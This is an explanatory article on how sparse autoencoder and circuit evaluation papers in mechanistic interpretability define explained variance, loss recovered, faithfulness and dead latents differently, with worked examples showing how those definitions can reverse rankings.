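# Incommensurable metrics in comparisons of interpretability methods

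## The methods being compared and the quantities they report

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network. Much of the work develops methods that break a network's internal states into simpler parts, in the hope that a person can say what each part stands for. A paper proposing a new method usually shows it beating older ones on a few scores, such as how much of the internal state it captures and how few parts it needs to do so. Papers often define scores with the same name differently, so a method can score higher because of the definition alone. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) name incompatible metrics as one reason progress is hard to measure.

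### Activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the token is represented by a vector of numbers called its activation. Researchers want to identify the properties that the network represents in this vector, called features, such as the text being in French or the word naming a country. Features are hard to identify from individual numbers in the vector because many of these numbers respond to several unrelated properties.

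The leading hypothesis for this is superposition, in which the network represents more features than the activation has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that reading out one feature therefore also picks up some of every overlapping feature present on the same token.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network meant to undo the overlap. It learns a dictionary of directions, usually many more than the activation has dimensions, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. Each learned unit, called a latent, has a rule for when it fires and a direction that it adds to the reconstruction. A latent is only a candidate for a feature, but older papers use "feature" for both, so the "dead features" in the literature are dead latents.

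Writing $x$ for the activation, $z$ for the values of the latents and $\hat{x}$ for the reconstruction, the SAE computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row per latent, and the function $\sigma$ turns most of the results into zeros. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the loss

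$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

small on average, where $S$ is a penalty on using too many latents and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Some designs drop the penalty and build the limit into $\sigma$.

In a small example, the activation is $x = (2,\ 0.5)$ and three latents have the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6,\ 0.8)$. Each encoder row equals its latent's direction, every encoder bias is −1, the decoder bias is zero, and $\sigma$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The dot products of the encoder rows with $x$ are 2, 0.5 and 1.6. The bias lowers them to 1, −0.5 and 0.6, and ReLU sets the second to zero, so $z = (1,\ 0,\ 0.6)$. The decoder adds $1 \times (1, 0)$ and $0.6 \times (0.6,\ 0.8)$ to get $(1.36,\ 0.48)$, with a squared error of 0.41. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained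 a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents on the activations of OpenAI's GPT-4.

### What each sparsity mechanism fixes

The original recipe combines ReLU with an L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' values. The researcher chooses $\lambda$, and training determines how many latents are active. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) describes two drawbacks. First, the penalty falls when values get smaller, even if the same latents fire, so training pushes the values below what a good reconstruction needs. The toy pass has a similar flaw, because the bias that silenced the second latent also took 1 off each of the others. Second, halving all the encoder's weights and biases and doubling the decoder's directions halves the penalty without changing which latents fire or the reconstruction. Researchers usually prevent this by holding every dictionary direction to length one.

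TopK, the design that Gao and colleagues used, keeps the $k$ largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero. This fixes the number of active latents without a sparsity penalty. With $k = 1$ and no encoder bias, the toy SAE above gives $z = (2, 0, 0)$ and a squared error of 0.25, a lower error than before, with one fewer active latent. The drawback is that a token with almost nothing to represent gets the same number of latents as a complicated one.

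JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced, gives each latent its own threshold. Values below the threshold become zero, and values above it pass through unchanged. Training adjusts the thresholds under a penalty on the number of active latents, so that number can vary from token to token. Researchers can't set the average number directly, so they train several SAEs with different penalty weights $\lambda$ and pick the ones closest to the sparsity they wanted.

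BatchTopK is a compromise between these designs. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the $n \times k$ largest values across a batch of $n$ tokens, which fixes the average number of active latents per token at $k$ but lets the number vary between tokens. In their trained SAE, some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80. After training, one global threshold replaces the batch rule, so the average on new text can differ from $k$ and has to be measured.

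Matryoshka SAEs, from *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), keep the BatchTopK selection rule but divide the dictionary into nested parts, each of which has to reconstruct the activation alone. The smallest part contains the first few latents, and each larger part adds more until the last includes the whole dictionary. The early latents therefore have to represent general features instead of leaving them to specialised latents later in the list. Shi and colleagues report that on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, this reduced absorption, in which a general latent stays inactive because a more specific one has taken over part of its function, from 0.49 to 0.05. It also lowered explained variance by two percentage points, so the method did better on one metric and worse on the other.

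Two other families differ from SAEs in their inputs and targets. A transcoder takes the input of a network component, usually a layer's feed-forward block, and its target is that component's output. A crosscoder takes the activations of several layers or several models and reconstructs them all from one shared set of latents.

### Scores without an answer key

Four quantities recur in comparisons of these methods. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the target that the reconstructions capture. L0 is the average number of latents active per token. A dead latent is one that never or almost never fires over some stretch of text. Redundancy is the degree to which several latents duplicate one another.

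None of the four shows whether the latents match the network's features, and nobody can test this directly in a real language model, because training does not produce a list of what the network has learned to represent. Researchers can label concepts they have thought of and look for those, but these cover a small part of what the network represents, and the network may not represent a concept in the form a person would expect. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) attribute the reliance on proxies such as sparsity and reconstruction error to the lack of a direct test, and observe that most work on better SAEs mainly checks whether reconstruction has improved at a given sparsity.

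Researchers therefore choose between architectures using proxies, which can favor the wrong one. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a latent for each possible activation, yet it would reveal no structure. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated artificial activations from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average, and built the correct dictionary by hand. Choosing by reconstruction at equal sparsity would have meant rejecting that dictionary. When held to an L0 of 5, it had a mean squared error of 4.88, while a trained SAE at the same L0 reached 2.73 by blending correlated features into single latents.

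This is a toy model with orthogonal features, and the size of the effect in a language model is unknown. The argument depends only on the fact that a dictionary with lower error can be less faithful, as happens in this model. There are larger artificial tests, including *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which has 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. These tests allow a dictionary to be checked against the true features, though only for an artificial network.

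The proxies also disagree with one another. On Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at every sparsity they tried. But when they inserted the reconstructions into the running model, BatchTopK degraded the model's predictions less than JumpReLU only at the sparsest setting, 16 active latents. Karvonen and colleagues responded to such conflicts with a suite of eight metrics. A later audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), found that the suite ranks SAEs reliably only when they are obviously different.

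### How two numbers with one name fail to match

Two papers can report a metric with the same name and still give numbers that aren't comparable. This is harder to notice than disagreement between different metrics. It can happen in five ways, some more blameworthy than others.

Papers may use different formulas for the same metric. For explained variance, some code divides the total error by the total variance, while other code computes a ratio for each token and averages the ratios. StefanHex, who pointed out the discrepancy in an online post, had the impression that researchers see these as alternative definitions rather than as one correct formula and one bug. That seems fair, even if one of the formulas is easier to defend. Choosing either formula is legitimate, but leaving the choice unstated is a reporting fault. Comparing numbers computed with different formulas is an outright error,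 as is printing a formula that doesn't match the code.

Papers may report the same metric but use different thresholds or data samples. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a latent counts towards L0 only if its value exceeds a small cutoff, whereas *SynthSAEBench* counts a latent as active at any value above zero. The number of dead latents depends on both the threshold and the sample. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it has not fired for 10 million tokens, while Barez and colleagues mention 0.01 per cent of tokens as a possible cutoff. A latent that fires regularly once in a million tokens is alive by the first rule and dead by the second. The right cutoff depends on what the latents are for, so authors have to choose one, and readers cannot interpret the percentage of dead latents unless the paper states that choice.

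Some scores, such as loss recovered, depend on a reference point. Loss recovered measures how much of the damage from removing an activation disappears when the reconstruction takes its place, and "removing" can mean substituting zeros, the average activation or random noise. Zeros damage the model's predictions so badly that even a mediocre reconstruction scores very well. Using zeros, Gao and colleagues calculated a loss recovered of 98.2 per cent for their largest SAE. They also reported that GPT-4, running on that SAE's reconstructions, predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. Zero is a permissible reference, but it compresses the scores of good and poor SAEs into the last few points of the scale, and scores measured against zeros cannot be compared with scores measured against averages.

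Two methods may report the same metric but have different reconstruction targets. An SAE has to return the same vector it receives, while a transcoder receives the input to a model component and has to return that component's output. This difference is intended, but it makes an explained variance of 0.8 a different achievement in each case, so the gap between two such scores is little evidence of which method is better. The same problem can arise between two SAEs. Gao and colleagues centre every activation and scale it to length one before they measure the error, whereas with raw activations longer vectors contribute more to the error.

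Lastly, even when the formula, threshold, reference and target all agree, an uncontrolled quantity can change the score. L0 is the obvious candidate. Bussmann and colleagues note that the original JumpReLU evaluation took the SAE closest to the desired sparsity from each sweep, and so ended up directly comparing SAEs with significantly different sparsity levels. Dictionary size also matters because more latents make a low error easier to reach, so Gao and colleagues regard comparing errors across sizes as "not a fair comparison". Barez and colleagues warn that a win over an L1-trained baseline SAE partly reflects the shrinkage of the baseline's values. They add that two training runs of one design with different random seeds can differ by more than two designs do, and that few published comparisons have rigorously dealt with this.

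Other uncontrolled quantities come from the measuring procedure. A common test of a latent is to switch it off and record the effect at the token where it activates most strongly. In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) matched the latents of two SAEs that Google had released for the same model and found that even nearly identical latents often peaked at different tokens. The apparent disagreement between dictionaries accounted for 7.6 and 11.9 per cent of the variance in the measurements, and it fell to almost nothing once Noël measured every dictionary at the same token. Interpretability scores have a similar weakness when one language model describes each latent and another grades the description. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues found that such scores depended on how they had set up the pipeline, and so did not reflect stable properties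 of the latents.

If a paper leaves a quantity uncontrolled and credits the method with the difference, the comparison is wrong, not just underdescribed. The method's advantage may disappear or reverse once someone matches the definition or the uncontrolled quantity. Exact matching is not always possible, since nobody can set a JumpReLU SAE to an exact L0. Karvonen and colleagues advise training several SAEs of each kind, with L0 anywhere from 20 to 200, and comparing them across the whole range. This controls for average L0, but a TopK SAE still uses a fixed number of latents on every token, while a BatchTopK SAE can vary the number. Arguably that difference should remain, because it is part of what the comparison is meant to test.

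## Explained variance and loss recovered: several formulas under one name

The best-documented mismatch in explained variance comes from a weekend experiment by Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research who posts as StefanHex. He wanted to know how meaningful it is that SAEs explain most of the variance in activations. If the activations just fall into clusters, an ordinary clustering method should do about as well. He used k-means, which sorts activations into a fixed number of groups and replaces each activation with its group's average. This is roughly an SAE with one active latent per token. He took the activations from layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, a small open model, and the SAE scores from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAEBench's results.

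In results posted on *StefanHex's Shortform*, clustering at first seemed to explain up to 90 per cent of the variance, which only SAEs with more than 100 active latents could match. The interpretability researcher Josh Engels tried to reproduce this and got 60 per cent. Engels replied in the thread that the figure rose to 72 per cent with StefanHex's code for the metric.

One of the comparison's two faults was that the code had not subtracted the mean activation before computing the variance, so it divided the error by the average squared length of the activations, which is larger than the variance. Fixing this lowered the explained variance of 4,096 clusters from 88.9 to 85.7 per cent in layer 3 and from 80.4 to 72.0 per cent in layer 4. The unexplained share in layer 4 grew by a factor of about 1.43, and Engels's two figures, 28 and 40 per cent unexplained, differ by the same factor.

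StefanHex considered this the minor fault. The major one was that SAEBench computed explained variance with a different formula, so comparing its published numbers with the new ones gave "nonsense results". When the same formula was used throughout, clustering lost its apparent advantage. It explained 72 to 87 per cent of the variance, comparable to the most basic SAEs and below the better ones, which often exceed 90 per cent. StefanHex concluded that the experiment was not evidence for or against SAEs.

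Even the minor fault changed the results by up to eight percentage points, which is a lot in this literature. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) compared four SAE designs on Gemma 2 2B, and all four explained between 70 and 73 per cent of the variance. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) reports that its new crosscoder typically stays within one or two points of the standard ones. A change of formula could easily produce or hide differences of that size.

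### Four formulas for the unexplained share

The formulas are easier to compare as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is one minus the explained variance. Let $x_n$ be the activation at token $n$, $\hat{x}_n$ its reconstruction, $\mu$ the mean activation and $N$ the number of tokens. Version A divides the total squared error by the total squared distance from the mean:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_A = \frac{\sum_n \lVert x_n - \hat{x}_n \rVert^2}{\sum_n \lVert x_n - \mu \rVert^2}.$$

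This is the usual definition in statistics and the one StefanHex prefers. A score of zero means perfect reconstruction, and a method that returned the mean activation for every token would score one.

Version B computes the ratio separately for each token and then averages the ratios:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_B = \frac{1}{N} \sum_n \frac{\lVert x_n - \hat{x}_n \rVert^2}{\lVert x_n - \mu \rVert^2}.$$

SAEBench used this version at the time of the note, as did SAELens, an open-source library for training and testing SAEs. It gives every token's relative error the same weight, so an error of a given size counts more on a token close to the mean. StefanHex thought this version seemed less principled and could not think of a natural quantity that it corresponds to. The result is not a fraction of the variance, and the denominator can come very close to zero, so a single token almost at the mean could dominate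 the average.

Version C, which Engels pointed out, computes a ratio for each of the $d$ dimensions of the activation and averages those:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_C = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{\sum_n (x_{nj} - \hat{x}_{nj})^2}{\sum_n (x_{nj} - \mu_j)^2}.$$

A dimension in which the activations barely vary counts as much as one in which they vary enormously.

Version D divides the variance of the error by the variance of the data:

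$$\mathrm{FVU}_D = \frac{\sum_j \mathrm{Var}(x_j - \hat{x}_j)}{\sum_j \mathrm{Var}(x_j)}.$$

It looks like version A in different notation, and both Luo and colleagues and *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* use it. But a variance ignores the average. If every reconstruction is off by the same vector, the error has no variance and version D gives a perfect score. With $\bar{r}$ for the average error vector, the relation between the two versions is

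$$\mathrm{FVU}_A = \mathrm{FVU}_D + \frac{\lVert \bar{r} \rVert^2}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \lVert x_n - \mu \rVert^2}.$$

Version D can therefore never be higher than version A. For an ordinary SAE, the two should be nearly equal on text like its training data, because the decoder bias can cancel a constant error, which lowers the training loss. They can differ when someone applies the SAE to activations with a different mean, such as those from a fine-tuned model or an unusual kind of text. Version D would then leave out part of the error.

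The related score $R^2$ raises the same issue. Shi and colleagues use it to measure how well a decoder recovers the value of a single feature. Their numerator is the squared error, so a constant offset does lower the score. Their target is the feature's own value, which researchers rarely know outside artificial models, so this $R^2$ isn't comparable to an SAE's explained variance.

### An example in which the winner changes

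Suppose eight tokens lie in opposite pairs around the mean. Six are at a squared distance of 1 from it and two are at a squared distance of 97, so the squared distances total 200. Method P leaves a squared error of 0.5 on each near token and 8.5 on each far one. Method Q leaves 0.1 on each near token and 19.7 on each far one.

Under version A, the total error is 20 for P and 40 for Q, which gives scores of 0.10 and 0.20. Under version B, each near token contributes its whole error, while the far tokens have theirs divided by 97:

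$$P: \frac{6 \times 0.5 + 2 \times 8.5/97}{8} \approx 0.40, \qquad Q: \frac{6 \times 0.1 + 2 \times 19.7/97}{8} \approx 0.13.$$

Explained variance is 90 per cent for P and 80 per cent for Q under version A, but 60 per cent for P and 87 per cent for Q under version B. Both calculations are correct. The ranking reverses because P is better on the two tokens that account for 97 per cent of the variance, while Q is better on the other six.

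Version C depends on the tokens' positions as well as their distances. Suppose the activations have two dimensions, with the near tokens on the first axis, the far tokens on the second, and each error along its token's own axis. P then leaves 50 per cent of the variance unexplained in the first dimension and 9 per cent in the second, an average of 0.29. Q leaves 10 and 20 per cent, an average of 0.15. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees without moving the tokens or reconstructions, each dimension receives half of the total variance and half of the total error. The averages become 0.10 for P and 0.20 for Q, so P again has the lower average.

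| Formula | FVU of P | FVU of Q | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: total error over total variance | 0.10 | 0.20 | P |
| B: ratio per token, averaged | 0.40 | 0.13 | Q |
| C: ratio per dimension, averaged | 0.29 | 0.15 | Q |
| C, after turning the axes by 45 degrees | 0.10 | 0.20 | P |
| D: variance of the error over variance of the data | 0.10 | 0.20 | P |

The last row assumes that the errors cancel within each pair, so neither method has a constant offset. Adding the same vector, with a squared length of 5, to all of P's reconstructions would raise P's total error from 20 to 60 and its version A score to 0.30, putting it behind Q. Its version D score would stay at 0.10.

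Far tokens like these occur in real language models, where the first token of a text often has an activation vector many times longer than the others. Under version A, a few such tokens can determine the result, so excluding them from an evaluation may change which of two methods ranks higher, even with the same formula.

Scaling all activations to the same length before training reduces the disagreement between versions A and B. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* does this, and Gao and colleagues do something similar. If the mean is short compared with the activations, all the scaled activations lie at about the same distance from it, so the two versions give nearly the same number. However, the score no longer measures how well the method handles activations at their original lengths.

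### What happens with real SAEs

The formulas can disagree about which method is better, though not necessarily often. StefanHex plotted versions A and B for a collection of real SAEs and found them approximately proportional within each layer, concluding that using version B to compare SAEs "doesn't make a big difference as long as one is consistent".

StefanHex's explanation is that changing the denominator only changes how much each token counts. If a method does equally well on tokens near the mean and on the rest, the new weights add some noise and rescale the total. P and Q swap ranks because each does well on a different kind of token.

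Independent work gives some reason to expect real SAEs to resemble one another in this respect. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that a linear function of the original activation can predict more than 90 per cent of the length of the reconstruction error, and that larger SAEs mostly reconstruct poorly in the same contexts as smaller ones. If the same tokens are hard for every SAE, giving those tokens more or less weight should move all the scores together.

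So a reversal is unlikely when someone scores similar SAEs on one layer with one formula, but mixing formulas is still an error. Suppose the unexplained fraction on some layer is 1.5 times as large under version B as under version A. An SAE that leaves 10 per cent unexplained under version A leaves 15 per cent under version B, and looks worse than a rival that another paper reports at 12 per cent under version A. The ratio between the versions also differed between layers 3 and 4, so a comparison across layers can depend on which formula is chosen, even if everyone uses the same one. A method that distributes its errors differently from an SAE, as clustering might, could break the proportionality between the versions.

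StefanHex contacted SAEBench's developers about replacing version B or offering both versions, and expected to propose the same change for SAELens. SAEBench's code is still in development, and its package page, *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, directs users who want to reproduce the paper's results to a separate branch that will not change. An explained variance from SAEBench is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version of the code produced it.

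For each activation, the SAELens code in question divided the sum of squared errors over the activation's dimensions by the sum of squared distances from the mean. It then averaged the results over tokens. Because the code divides one sum by another, it can look like version A, and at least one participant in the discussion misread it at first.

### Loss recovered and its reference point

Explained variance treats errors in all directions alike, although the network may depend heavily on some directions and hardly at all on others. Loss recovered measures how the errors affect the network's predictions. The researcher runs the model on the same text with the activation intact, with the reconstruction in its place, and with the activation removed, or ablated. Each run has a loss, which is higher when the model gives less probability to the correct next token. If the three losses are $L$, $L_{\text{rec}}$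 and $L_{\text{abl}}$, then

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{abl}} - L_{\text{rec}}}{L_{\text{abl}} - L}.$$

A model's loss might rise from 3.0 to 3.2 when the SAE's reconstructions replace its activations. If replacing the activations with zeros raises the loss to 10, the SAE recovers 6.8 of the 7 points of added loss, or 97 per cent. If replacing them with their mean raises the loss to 5, the same SAE recovers 1.8 of 2 points, or 90 per cent.

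A worse SAE, with a loss of 3.4, would score 94 per cent against zeros and 80 per cent against the mean. Any fixed reference ranks the two SAEs correctly on the same model, layer and text, but the gap between them is three points against zeros and ten against the mean. If one paper scores the better SAE against the mean and another scores the worse SAE against zeros, the worse one appears better, at 94 per cent to 90.

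Both references are in use. SAELens measures its score against zeros, as Gao and colleagues did for GPT-4, while *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* uses the mean activation of the batch. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a blog post, does without an ablation and divides the added loss by the model's own loss:

$$1 - \frac{L_{\text{rec}} - L}{L}.$$

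The first SAE in the example scores 93 per cent on this scale, and a score of zero means that the loss has doubled. The post warns against comparing the size of such scores across papers without converting them, and notes that differences in the models' own losses can affect comparisons between models. An added loss of 0.2 lowers the score by about 7 points for a model with a loss of 3.0 and by 10 points for one with a loss of 2.0, so the better model looks harder to reconstruct.

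Converting between references is simple when a paper reports the losses. The added loss is the share not recovered multiplied by the increase in loss from the ablation, and in the example it is 0.2 under both references. A percentage alone isn't enough, because that increase differs between models and layers. At a layer where zero ablation raises the loss only to 6, the same reconstruction loss of 3.2 would be 93 per cent recovered.

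Makelov, Lange and Nanda, in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024), favour the mean as the reference. The case for it is that activations often have a large component that is the same for every token, and the later layers have adapted to it during training. Setting activations to zero removes that component too, so much of the damage may come from giving those layers an input unlike any they normally receive. Using the mean keeps that component and removes only what distinguishes one token from another.

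In the example, a useless method that returned the mean activation for every token would have a loss of 5. With zeros as the reference, it would recover 5 of the 7 points, or 71 per cent, even though its explained variance under version A would be zero. With the mean as the reference, its loss recovered would also be zero, so the two metrics would at least give the same score to a method that provides no information.

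The mean depends on the text used to compute it, and if activations fall into separate clusters, it may lie in a region that real activations never reach. Replacing an activation with one from a randomly chosen token avoids the second problem, but unlike the mean, it supplies misleading information, which may do more damage.

Two SAEs on the same model, layer and text can be compared by their added loss, without a reference. But added loss can miss changes that cancel out, since a reconstruction may make some predictions worse and others better by luck. The KL divergence, one of the metrics in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, measures how far the model's predicted probabilities move and is zero only if they stay the same.

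### The same choice in circuit faithfulness

Research on circuits uses almost the same formula. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that supposedly carries out a particular task, such as completing a sentence with the right one of two names. To test it, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how well the network still performs. If $m$ is the performance of the full network, the circuit alone, or the network with everything ablated, then

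$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{all ablated})}{m(\text{full network}) - m(\text{all ablated})}.$$

The choice of ablation matters more here than in loss recovered because it not only sets the zero point of the scale but also determines what the circuit receives from the rest of the network during the test. Changing the ablation can therefore reverse the ranking of two circuits, even on the same network and task.

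Suppose a component outside the first circuit signals, on every prompt, that the next word should be a name. Replacing the component's output with its mean over the prompts preserves this signal, so the circuit only has to choose between the two names. Replacing the output with zeros deletes the signal, and the circuit may fail. A second circuit that includes the component but is slightly worse at choosing between the names would score lower than the first under mean replacement and higher under zero replacement.

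Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024) that scores for published circuits changed considerably with seemingly minor decisions, including what replaced the ablated values and whether the researchers ablated whole components or the connections between them. They concluded that the task a circuit has to perform depends on the ablation used to test it. On that view, faithfulness scores from different ablations measure different things, and none of them is the circuit's true score.

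The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues released in 2025, addresses this by fixing the procedure. It replaces the values outside the circuit with those from a counterfactual prompt, a version of the original altered so that the correct answer changes. It then measures faithfulness over a range of circuit sizes and summarises the results in two scores, one for how well the circuits perform the task and one for how closely they match the full network. Methods entered in the benchmark can be compared with one another, but their scores still can't be compared with those from earlier papers that replaced the values with zeros or means.

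## Dead features: how long a latent must be silent

Dead latents take up room in a dictionary without contributing to any reconstruction. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) notes that Anthropic's SAE with 34 million latents had only about 12 million alive, while 7 per cent of the 16 million latents in OpenAI's GPT-4 SAE were dead. OpenAI's SAE therefore had about 15 million live latents, more than Anthropic's, despite being about half the size.

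No finite amount of text can show that a latent will never fire, and the cutoffs that researchers use instead differ by a factor of thousands.

### Training remedies and their triggers

Some of these cutoffs are used for training rather than for the reported score. A silent latent has no effect on the reconstruction, so it gets no training signal and tends to stay silent. Barez and colleagues list poor starting weights and a sparsity penalty that is too strong early in training as two common causes of silence.

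Researchers have two main remedies for dead latents. Resampling periodically gives them new weights, based on examples that the SAE reconstructs badly. The other remedy is an auxiliary loss, which Gao and colleagues introduced for SAEs under the name AuxK. It trains a few hundred of the dead latents to reconstruct the error that the active latents leave, which gives those dead latents a signal they would otherwise lack.

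Both remedies need a rule for which latents to treat. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (Baker and Li, 2025) applies the auxiliary loss to any latent that TopK has not selected for 1,000 tokens. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025) uses a threshold of 5 million inputs, each representing one point on the globe. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) uses a threshold of 10 million activations.

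A short silence threshold is reasonable for triggering an auxiliary loss, because a working latent wrongly counted as dead gets only a small extra update. Resampling is riskier because it erases whatever the latent had learned. Neither rule has to be a good definition of a dead latent, and it would be a mistake to quote Baker and Li's 1,000 tokens as one.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, use one threshold for resetting neurons during training and a lower one for reporting them as dead. They trained a small language model whose own neurons follow a TopK rule. Every 1,000 training steps, they reset the weights of any neuron that fired on fewer than five tokens in a million. In the results, they count a neuron as dead only if it fires on fewer than one token in a million on validation data. A neuron that fires on three tokens in a million would therefore be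 reset during training but counted as alive in the results.

A score needs more careful interpretation when the same rule also serves as the trigger. Under Li's rule, no latent can be dead before training has covered 10 million activations, so every earlier checkpoint shows zero dead latents regardless of how the latents behave. The count is informative at later checkpoints, which had at most 3 dead latents out of 16,384.

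### Definitions behind the reported score

Kassem and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not fired on any of the last 10 million training tokens. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), which applies SAEs to a medical search system, counts a latent as dead only if it fires on none of the training documents or queries. *SynthSAEBench* applies the same rule to its evaluation data. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, count a latent as dead if it does not fire on any of 100,000 held-out examples. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* counts a latent as dead if it fires below a minimum rate, typically one in 10,000.

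*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* counts a latent as dead if it has been silent for 10,000 training steps, or between 10 and 50 million tokens. The window is long so that rare features have a chance to fire. The paper also logs how many latents are silent within a single batch, but warns that this count is noisy and often includes rare, meaningful features as dead.

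### The chance of staying silent

Suppose a latent fires on each token with probability $p$, independently of the other tokens. The chance that it stays silent over $N$ tokens is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}.$$

A latent that fires on average once in 10 million tokens has a 90 per cent chance of being silent over 1 million tokens, a 37 per cent chance over 10 million, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance over 100 million. The same latent may therefore be counted as dead in a short test and alive in a longer one.

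A latent has an even chance of counting as dead when $pN$ is about 0.69. This puts silence windows and minimum rates on one scale:

| Source | Rule | Firing rate at the borderline |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and Li (trigger) | silent for 1,000 tokens | 1 in 1,400 |
| *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* | rate below 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Simon and colleagues | silent on 100,000 examples | 1 in 140,000 |
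| Korznikov and colleagues | rate below 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| MacMillan and Ouellette (trigger) | silent for 5 million inputs | 1 in 7 million |
| Kassem and colleagues | silent for 10 million tokens | 1 in 14 million |

Excluding the triggers, the thresholds behind the reported scores differ by a factor of more than 1,000. "Fired at least once" has no fixed place in the table because its threshold depends on the size of the dataset. Under that rule, enlarging the evaluation set can lower the number of dead latents but not raise it.

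A silence window also does not sharply separate dead latents from live ones. A latent with a 95 per cent chance of counting as dead would still have a 5 per cent chance if it fired about 60 times as often. At firing rates between these two, whether a latent counts as dead depends largely on chance.

A longer window can change which method looks better. Suppose two dictionaries have 10,000 latents each. In the first, 2,000 latents fire on average once in 10 million tokens. In the second, 1,000 never fire. All the others fire often. Over 1 million tokens, about 18 per cent of the first dictionary and 10 per cent of the second count as dead. Over 10 million tokens, the figures are about 7 and 10 per cent, so the first dictionary looks better. Which result is more useful depends on whether the rare latents represent rare features or noise, which neither count measures.

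The same arithmetic affects the recovery rate in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, which is the share of latents silent in one window that fire in the next. If every silent latent fired on average once in 10 million tokens and the windows were 10 million tokens long, the recovery rate would be 63 per cent, even if training had stopped and nothing had recovered.

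Real latents don't fire independently from token to token. A latent for a rare language may fire 100 times in one document and then not again for thousands of documents. If it averages one firing in 10 million tokens but always fires in bursts of 100, the chance of silence over 10 million tokens is 99 per cent, compared with 37 per cent if the firings were independent. In the weather model, 5 million inputs are only 122 snapshots of the globe, or about a month at four snapshots a day. If training went through the years in order, a latent that fired in only one season would count as dead for part of every year.

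### Alive but rarely used

A latent can pass all of these tests and still be active on very few tokens. Baker and Li trained TopK SAEs with 2,048 latents, 256 of them active per token, on a small language model. If TopK selected all latents equally often, each would be active on 12.5 per cent of tokens. They call a latent near-dead if its rate is below a tenth of this uniform rate, and they also report the share of latents below half of it.

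Over a million tokens, TopK selected 99.3 per cent of the latents at least once, so by that standard almost none were dead. Yet 75.4 per cent of them, about 1,540, were active at less than a tenth of the uniform rate. Together, these could fill at most 19 of the 256 places on an average token. If TopK filled every place, the other 500 or so latents must have been active on nearly half of all tokens on average. MacMillan and Ouellette use "dead" for a similar pattern, in which a few latents fire on every example and most of the dictionary is underused.

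The near-dead share of 75.4 per cent measures how unevenly the SAE uses its latents, not the share of the dictionary that was wasted or the share that never fires. The threshold, a tenth of the uniform rate, is one token in 80 here, so a latent just below it would fire more than 100,000 times in 10 million tokens. Some features of language are much rarer than that. The threshold also depends on the SAE's design. With 32 active latents out of 16,384, as in Li's SAEs, it is about one token in 5,000.

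Baker and Li accept a difference in liveness between SAEs only if it goes in the same direction at two thresholds, a tenth and half of the uniform rate. Their TopK SAE with an added penalty on large latent values had almost no latents below a tenth of the uniform rate, but 18.4 per cent below half of it. A partly matched version of the variational SAE that their paper examines had more latents below the first threshold and fewer below the second. A paper that reported only one threshold could therefore have presented the variational SAE as either better or worse. Baker and Li treat such a result as a change in the shape of the distribution, with no overall gain or loss in liveness.

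Using two thresholds is a sensible precaution, but a third could still give a different result. Plotting the firing rates of all the latents avoids this problem, and SAEBench records the data needed for the plot.

### Feature absorption and the ReLU reversal

Dead latents can also change scores that seem unrelated to them. The clearest case involves feature absorption, a fault that sparsity encourages when one concept implies another.

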